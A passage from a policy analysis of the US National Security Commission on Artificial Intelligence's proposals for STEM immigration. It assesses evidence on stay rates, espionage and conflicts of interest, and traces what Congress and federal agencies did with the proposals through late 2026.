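The commission had rejected a ban and, according to CSET's summary, concluded that one would benefit the Chinese Communist Party. Stay rates are the best evidence for that view. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a 2026 policy brief, cites National Science Foundation data showing that 83 percent of Chinese science and engineering PhDs from 2017 to 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. Students who train and then go home, as Cotton describes, are the exception, and a ban would mostly keep out people who would have worked in the United States.

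People who stay in the United States can still spy. The brief also cites a count by *MIT Technology Review* of 77 cases under the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Only 19 of the cases included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property, and about a third of the 77 had led to convictions by 2021. Prosecutors therefore seem to have found less spying by researchers than the publicity implied, though the count leaves out any spies who were not caught.

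*International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), a report by a National Academies committee, found that the benefits of admitting foreign students and keeping research open "far outweigh" the costs and risks of not doing so, and that eliminating the risk entirely would do more harm than good. This is expert judgment, and the committee put no dollar figure on either side. The report also noted that restriction harms security, because the Defense Department has more trouble finding people with advanced STEM degrees who can hold clearances when fewer foreign graduates become permanent residents.

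The evidence is strong enough to reject a ban on all Chinese graduate students in STEM, but it is much less helpful for deciding how strict the screening should be for, say, a student joining a laboratory that designs advanced chips.

### Rivalry and suspicion

The Quincy Institute objects instead that Washington judges talent policy by whether China advances. It would ask whether the United States gains more from openness than it loses. By that test, China's progress is one consideration among several, and broad restrictions do badly because American laboratories depend on foreign students more than China depends on American ones. Restrictions also give China a reason to build its own research system, which Americans can observe less easily.

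The brief argues against zero-sum policy in general, and its recommendations are close to the commission's. It proposes clearer routes to permanent residence for STEM graduates, visas that suit entrepreneurs, and controls on particular projects and technologies.

The difference in reasoning still matters. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted to draw talent to the United States "and, just as important, away from competing countries." Someone who accepts that goal but doubts the stay rates, or trusts vetting less, can support Cotton's ban. The Quincy argument is harder to use in support of a ban because it rests on what immigrants do for the United States.

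Security language can also drive away the people a policy is meant to attract. In one survey cited in the brief, 42 percent of American scientists of Chinese descent felt the government had racially profiled them. Departures of China-born scientists rose by about 75 percent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The National Academies committee found that the China Initiative had lasting chilling effects. The pandemic and China's recruiting probably account for some of the departures, and the initiative began before the commission first met. But the special visa review the commission supported would fall heavily on Chinese applicants, so it could undo some of the goodwill that green cards were supposed to win.

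### The commissioners' employers

The Economic Policy Institute counted three of the four technology companies that employed commissioners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among the 30 largest H-1B employers in 2019. It reported that the three legally paid many of their H-1B workers less than the local median for the job. Schmidt had also formed his views before the commission existed. Lui (2017) reported in *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt Calls Limiting H-1B Work Visas America’s ‘Stupidest Policy’* that he attacked proposed limits on the H-1B in May 2017, as executive chairman of Google's parent company.

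The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* objects to Schmidt's broader influence in Washington, not to anything about immigration. It criticizes, among other things, his hiring of most of the commission's staff for a private venture, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

These facts show a conflict of interest, because companies that employ thousands of engineers stand to gain when more engineers are available. That is a good reason to check the commission's claims about scarcity against other evidence. But the facts don't show that the companies shaped the proposals, which the other 11 commissioners also accepted. Some of the proposals would hurt an employer that profits from workers who cannot leave, since green cards and easier job changes would let those workers leave. The plan also did not change the H-1B cap.

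### How many more graduates would stay

According to the National Science Foundation, about three-quarters of the foreign science and engineering PhDs who graduated between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. The doctoral green card could therefore increase the number who stay only by keeping some of the remaining quarter.

It is less certain how many of them left because of immigration rules. The Institute for Progress reports that, in a survey of AI PhDs, one-third of those who had left the United States called immigration constraints "highly relevant" to the decision. In other accounts of the survey, 60 percent cited immigration. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure also includes people who found immigration somewhat relevant. That is a guess, but the two figures make a reasonable range.

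The table assumes that a quarter of graduates leave, that PhDs in other STEM fields resemble those in AI, and that everyone who blamed immigration would have stayed if given a green card. The first row uses the National Foundation for American Policy's estimate of 10,000 doctoral green cards a year as the size of the graduating class. The second uses a larger class, in case that estimate excludes graduates who would decline a green card.

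| Foreign STEM PhDs a year | Would leave anyway under current rules | Kept, if one-third left over immigration | Kept, if 60 percent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,500 | about 830 | 1,500 |
| 15,000 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 2,250 |

A gain of roughly 800 to 2,300 researchers a year is useful but modest, and the number is probably toward the low end, since people who call a reason relevant often have other reasons too. The effect on China would be even smaller. About 170 of every 1,000 Chinese graduates leave, and under the same assumptions 60 to 100 of them would stay, which is unlikely to force a dilemma on Beijing.

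The estimate leaves out students who would come to the United States because they could get a green card after graduating. This could be the larger effect, since *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026) finds that universities are the main way the country recruits and keeps skilled STEM workers. The estimate also leaves out the benefit to graduates who stay anyway, who could start companies or change jobs years earlier with a green card. The Institute for Progress considers that delay under the present system a serious loss.

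One departure can matter more than hundreds of others, although nobody can identify it in advance. Neufeld (2026) told Congress about Erdal Arikan, a Turkish scientist trained at Caltech and MIT who could not get a green card and went home. His later work on polar codes, a way of correcting errors in transmitted data, became a foundation of Chinese 5G networks.

### Whether researchers are still scarce

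The commission's premise that talent is scarce was weakest for computing workers in general, and it has weakened further. The Economic Policy Institute, citing the New York Federal Reserve, says recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering have the highest unemployment of any major. The Institute also expects AI to reduce demand for them. The Economic Innovation Group considers most claims of a labor shortage impossible to measure, but makes an exception for industries that matter to national security. The National Academies committee, however, expected demand for STEM talent to exceed domestic supply for the foreseeable future.

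It is harder to judge how far AI will take over AI research, and the effect on the commission's plan can only be inferred. If AI systems come to do most of what a new PhD graduate does, computing power becomes the scarcer input and having more graduates matters less. If people still have to choose problems and catch mistakes, each good researcher directs more work and becomes more valuable. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably finish after 2030, by which time either could be true. The case for keeping people who already have the skills is therefore safer than the case for recruiting new students to do AI research. Neither case settles how much talent is needed in fields such as chip manufacturing or biology, where much of the work happens in a laboratory.

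## What Congress and federal agencies did with the proposals

Congress has not enacted any of the commission's four legislative proposals. Federal agencies carried out parts of three of the four tasks for the executive branch, all under President Biden. The table gives outcomes up to December 2026, and its last column distinguishes those the commission itself pushed for from those that only resembled its advice.

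| Proposal | Outcome | What happened | Link to the commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green cards for STEM PhDs | Not adopted | House passed a similar plan in February 2022; negotiators dropped it that summer | Schmidt and Work lobbied for it, but the idea was older |
| Twice as many employment-based green cards | Not adopted | Base cap is still 140,000 | A 2021 Biden bill went further, but the White House announced it before the final report |
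| Entrepreneur visa | Not adopted | House passed a founder visa in February 2022; negotiators dropped it | Similar idea, with a longer history |
| Emerging and disruptive technology visa | Not adopted | Congress did not create it | None |
| Wider O-1A criteria | Partly adopted | New guidance in January 2022; applicants still need three of eight criteria | Close match, cause unproven |
| International Entrepreneur Rule | Partly adopted, part later reversed | Revived in May 2021; an October 2023 order favored AI founders until its repeal in January 2025 | Close match, cause unproven |
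| Easier job changes | Partly adopted | Guidance on "compelling circumstances" in June 2023 | Match, cause unproven |
| Recovery of unused green cards | Not adopted | House passed it in November 2021; the Senate left it out | Similar idea, with a longer history |

### The letter to the Senate

Six weeks after the final report, Schmidt and Work wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which handles immigration, about the doctoral green card proposal. Stockler (2021), in *AI Commission Urges Nixing Visa Limits For STEM Workers*, dates their letter to the week of April 13. According to Federal News Network, they urged the committee to exempt people with advanced STEM degrees from the green card limits and attached draft legislation. The draft covered only doctorates, on the same terms as the final report, so it was narrower than the request.

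The chairmen wrote that the country should stop educating top students "only to let them return home to work for our competitors." The commission's legislative staff said they would keep pressing its recommendations until it closed in October. A year later, Charles Grassley of Iowa, the top Republican on the committee, did more than anyone else to keep the idea from becoming law.

### Biden's immigration bill

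The first bill that matched the commission's advice came from the White House. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) announced the plan on January 20, Biden's first day in office, and House Democrats introduced it as the *U.S. Citizenship Act* (2021) on February 18. The commission's final report came out in March. CSET's *AI Commission*, which compares the bill with the report, notes that the bill already contained the green card for STEM PhDs.

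The bill would have made more green cards available to workers than the commission's proposal, even though its annual cap was lower. KPMG's *United States* (2021) describes an increase in the cap from 140,000 to 170,000, while the commission proposed 280,000. The bill would also have stopped counting spouses and children toward the cap, so all 170,000 cards could have gone to workers, compared with about 115,000 under the commission's amendment. The bill would have abolished the per-country limit as well, which the commission would have kept for everyone except the doctoral graduates covered by its proposal.

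The same bill offered legal status to millions of undocumented immigrants, so it had almost no Republican support. It needed 60 votes in the Senate and never advanced. An article on the law firm Norris McLaughlin's website calls it a "messaging or placeholder bill."

### The America COMPETES Act

The doctoral green card came closest to becoming law in 2022, as part of a bill on competition with China. The Senate had passed its version in June 2021 with nothing on immigration. The House passed its version, the America COMPETES Act, on February 4, 2022, by 222 to 210, according to the National Immigration Forum's *Immigration Provisions in the America COMPETES Act*. One Republican voted for it.

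Section 80303 of the House bill exempted STEM doctoral graduates and their families from the caps. *Research Security Provisions Not Enacted in CHIPS and Science Act of 2022* (2023), a comparison by the Association of American Universities, shows how the section differed from the commission's plan. The section accepted equivalent foreign doctorates, counted health professions as STEM, and let doctoral students openly seek a green card while on a student visa. It also covered some master's graduates if they worked in a critical industry.

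The House bill was stricter than the commission's proposal in two ways. It required the degree to come from a research institution, where the commission's looser wording required only an "accredited" one, and it required applicants to have an approved EB-1 or EB-2 petition. It also offered founders of new companies a temporary visa and a route to permanent residence.

In May, 49 former security officials sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to keep the exemption. Axios' *Congress urged to ease immigration for foreign science talent* (2022) reported that the Republican senators Rob Portman and John Cornyn were open to it. The letter is the best evidence that the commission influenced the debate, because it quoted the commission's phrase "a national security imperative." Its signers included Work and Mac Thornberry, the former Republican congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the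 commission.

### Why it failed

A conference committee of 107 members from both chambers had to merge the two bills. At its first meeting in May, Grassley said he would oppose the House's immigration provisions, calling them "partisan" and "completely unrelated to countering China," as Roll Call's *Congress mulls immigration’s role in China competition strategy* (2022) reported. Many other Republicans would not change immigration law without tougher border security. Preston Huennekens of the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants less immigration, argued that lawmakers should focus on "enhancing American-grown STEM talent."

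Grassley later gave a different reason, telling Ambrose that he did not want to "establish the principle of doing immigration bills on other bills" (*Congress Searches for Compromise on Landmark Innovation Bill*, 2022). He said he no longer opposed fast-track visas for STEM graduates and would consider them in a separate immigration bill.

The procedural reason is hard to take at face value. Norris McLaughlin's article notes that only a few months earlier Grassley had praised the inclusion of new investor visa restrictions in a bill that was not about immigration. It also reports, citing unnamed sources, that Senate Democrats offered him several versions of the doctoral exemption and he refused them all. Still, he never argued in these statements that foreign PhDs were a security risk or took American jobs.

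Grassley could decide the matter alone because the bill needed at least ten Republican votes in the Senate, and Republican leaders deferred to him on immigration. Democrats also had a lot to lose, including $52 billion for the chip industry. Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat who led the effort in the House, conceded in June that without Grassley's agreement the provision "probably doesn't stay in." In July, Gilmer and Kreighbaum reported in *STEM Immigration Measure Hits Dead End as Competition Hopes Dim* that the Senate was moving ahead with a slimmer chip bill that left out the provision. That bill became the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022.

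### The defense bill

Lofgren's second plan was to attach the exemption to the defense authorization bill, which passes every year. An earlier one had created the commission. Two Republicans, John Curtis of Utah and Peter Meijer of Michigan, joined her and Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, as sponsors. According to Bloomberg Government's *STEM Immigration Pathway Gets Fresh Life in Defense Proposal*, this version was narrower than the one in the competition bill because applicants had to work in an industry critical to economic or national security.

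This time the obstacle was a budget rule. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the amendment would cost $1 billion over ten years. The sponsors added a $7,500 fee for each person who got a green card under it, but the House Ways and Means Committee said the fee was a tax, which House rules did not allow in the amendment. If the fee was meant to cover the whole cost, the sponsors expected about 133,000 people to pay it over the decade, or about 13,000 a year. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Measure for STEM Workers Adrift After Defense Flop* reported that the House Rules Committee ruled the amendment out of order in July.

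The House did agree to vote on Langevin's much smaller plan for scientists essential to national security. It had already passed an earlier version twice, but that version was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. It would have covered ten people a year at first, rising to 100.

*Plan to Grant More Green Cards to STEM Graduates Resurfaces* (Wilt, 2022) describes another attempt that autumn. Senators Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed amending a defense bill to provide more green cards for graduates of American universities who had a master's or doctorate in a STEM field and a related job offer. Supporters thought the weeks after the November election were their best chance for some time, but Congress finished the year without passing the amendment.

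### Unused green cards

Democrats tried to recover unused green cards through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House passed a bill in November 2021 that would have reissued cards left over since 1992. The Congressional Research Service estimated that 194,100 employment-based cards were available. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had put the figure above 326,000 as of 2009 and thought it had probably grown since. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the Congressional Research Service used a State Department method and a different starting year. The lower estimate is little more than a year's supply under the cap.

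In the Senate, reconciliation bills may contain only budget measures, and the parliamentarian advises on what qualifies. Supporters pointed out that Congress had recovered green cards through reconciliation in 2005. According to a congressional source quoted in Norris McLaughlin's article, the parliamentarian replied that nobody had objected at the time, so her predecessor had never approved it. The bill eventually became the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which contained no green card measures.

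### What the Biden agencies changed

The International Entrepreneur Rule was the quickest success. The first Trump administration had proposed to abolish it, but in May 2021 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) withdrew that proposal and began promoting the rule to founders, two months after the commission had asked for almost exactly this. One of the commission's members, Jason Matheny, had also joined the White House staff that spring, which gave it a direct connection to the administration. The commission may therefore have influenced the decision, but the new administration was reversing many of its predecessor's immigration policies anyway.

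In January 2022, USCIS issued guidance on the O-1A with examples of how people with STEM doctorates could meet the criteria. Applicants still had to meet at least three. Over the next two years, use of the visa by people in STEM rose by 33 percent, though some of that increase was probably recovery from the pandemic.

On the same day, USCIS clarified the national interest waiver, which lets people with advanced degrees petition for an EB-2 green card without an employer. The clarification had the larger measurable effect, although the commission had not asked for it.

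| EB-2 petitions approved for people in STEM | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| With a national interest waiver | 5,600 | 21,240 |
| By other routes | 54,350 | 35,910 |
| Total | 59,950 | 57,150 |

Approvals with a waiver almost quadrupled while the total fell slightly, so the guidance seems mainly to have moved people from one route to another. The waiver exempts them from employer sponsorship and labor certification but not from the caps, so an Indian researcher with an approved waiver joins the same EB-2 line as everyone else.

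In June 2023, USCIS issued the guidance on job changes. It gave examples of "compelling circumstances," including some that could apply to workers who lose their jobs after years of waiting for a green card. The work permit remained an exception for hardship, so workers still could not use it simply to take a better offer.

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, combined several of these efforts in a section on AI talent. It directed DHS to make immigration easier for AI experts, including through the O-1A visa and the entrepreneur rule. It directed the Labor Department to ask the public whether AI and other STEM jobs belonged on Schedule A, a list of occupations with too few American workers, for which employers can skip the usual recruitment test. It also directed the State Department to reconsider which exchange visitors must go home for two years after their program.

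President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, after agencies had completed some of the work. In December 2024, the State Department had shortened its list of countries whose exchange visitors must return home, and DHS had published a rule that widened the H-1B cap exemption for research organizations. The revocation left both changes in place, along with the O-1A guidance, which was issued almost two years before the order. The guidance is the least secure of the three because USCIS can rewrite it without asking for public comment.

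### Trump's promise and the H-1B fee

As a candidate, Trump had proposed more than the commission did. On a podcast in June 2024, he said foreign students, including graduates of two-year colleges, should automatically get a green card with their diploma. His campaign soon narrowed this to thoroughly vetted graduates who would not undercut American wages. He has not put either version into effect in office, and only Congress could exempt graduates from the green card caps.

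His administration restricted temporary visas instead. In September 2025 Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B. It said employers had "deliberately exploited" the program "to replace, rather than supplement, American workers" with cheaper and less skilled labor. A month later USCIS said the fee generally did not apply to people already in the country who were changing from another status, such as a student visa. Most of the graduates the commission cared about were therefore exempt, and the fee applied mainly to people recruited from abroad.

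Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is lawful. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it against a challenge by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston struck it down in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). On July 24 an appeals court refused to suspend his order while the government appealed, according to Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). That decision kept the government from collecting the fee but did not settle whether it was lawful. The proclamation imposing the fee was due to expire that September unless Trump extended it.

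### Fees for OPT and new recruitment rules

On October 8, 2026, DHS proposed charging universities $70,000 the first time they recommend a student for OPT and $30,000 for each later recommendation. A STEM graduate who used all three years of OPT would normally need two recommendations, bringing the total to $100,000. O'Brien expects fees this large to "essentially destroy the OPT program." The comment period ended on November 9, and the rule was still a proposal when he wrote that month.

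The OPT fee matters more to the commission's aims than the H-1B charge, because most new graduates rely on OPT until an employer sponsors them. A university could pay the fee itself, stop recommending students for OPT, or pass the fee on to them, which a doctoral student on a stipend could hardly afford.

In November 2026 the administration also proposed stricter rules for the recruiting employers must do before sponsoring a worker for a green card. The commission had wanted to make sponsorship easier.

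### Congress since 2022

Members of both parties have objected to parts of this program. New Kerala's *US Lawmakers Warn Student Visa Curbs Could Hurt Innovation* (2026) describes a bipartisan letter in May against a proposed four-year limit on student stays, which is shorter than many doctoral programs. 660 AM The Answer's *Bipartisan lawmakers urge Trump to end $100k visa fee* reports that another bipartisan group urged Trump to drop the H-1B fee and work with Congress on "a modernized high-skilled immigration framework." Neither letter committed its signers to voting for more green cards.

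The main bill for that purpose is the Keep STEM Talent Act of 2025. The *Issue Brief* from NAFSA, an association of international educators, says the bill would exempt people with a STEM master's or doctorate from an American university from the caps. The 2023 version also required a job paying more than the median for the occupation, which partly answers the complaint about low wages. Sponsors have introduced the bill in successive Congresses without getting a vote.

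In 2024, a proposed amendment to the defense bill, called the FORTRESS Act, took a different approach. It would have given conditional green cards to up to 5,000 STEM experts a year, with full status after screening and three years of research work in critical fields. Only citizens of NATO countries and certain other partners, including India, could have applied. This restriction would have made the proposal easier to defend on security grounds, but it gave up the commission's aim of drawing scientists away from China.

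### Who still makes the case

People continued to make the commission's arguments after it ended. In May 2023, 70 security experts and former officials asked the House committee on competition with China to hold a hearing on foreign STEM talent, according to Axios' *Experts push Congress for more high skilled immigrants to compete with China* (2023). They included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center. That December the committee recommended work permits for STEM experts from allied countries, which fell well short of uncapped green cards.

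The National Academies committee went further in 2024, asking Congress for a new green card category for experts in critical fields. The category would be exempt from annual and per-country limits and explicitly open to foreign graduates of American universities. Like the commission, the committee also proposed a new version of the 1958 education act.

Business groups now spend much of their effort defending existing programs. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Bradley argues in *Letter of Support for HR 8013* that OPT keeps American-trained talent from going to competitors such as China. ITIF, a technology think tank, still wants faster green cards, particularly for graduates in computer science and engineering. Its paper *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025) cites a White House finding that 59 percent of AI-related doctorates in 2022 went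 to noncitizens.

Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project has continued to argue for recruiting skilled immigrants. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created on a similar model, has also argued for this. It published its main report in April 2025.
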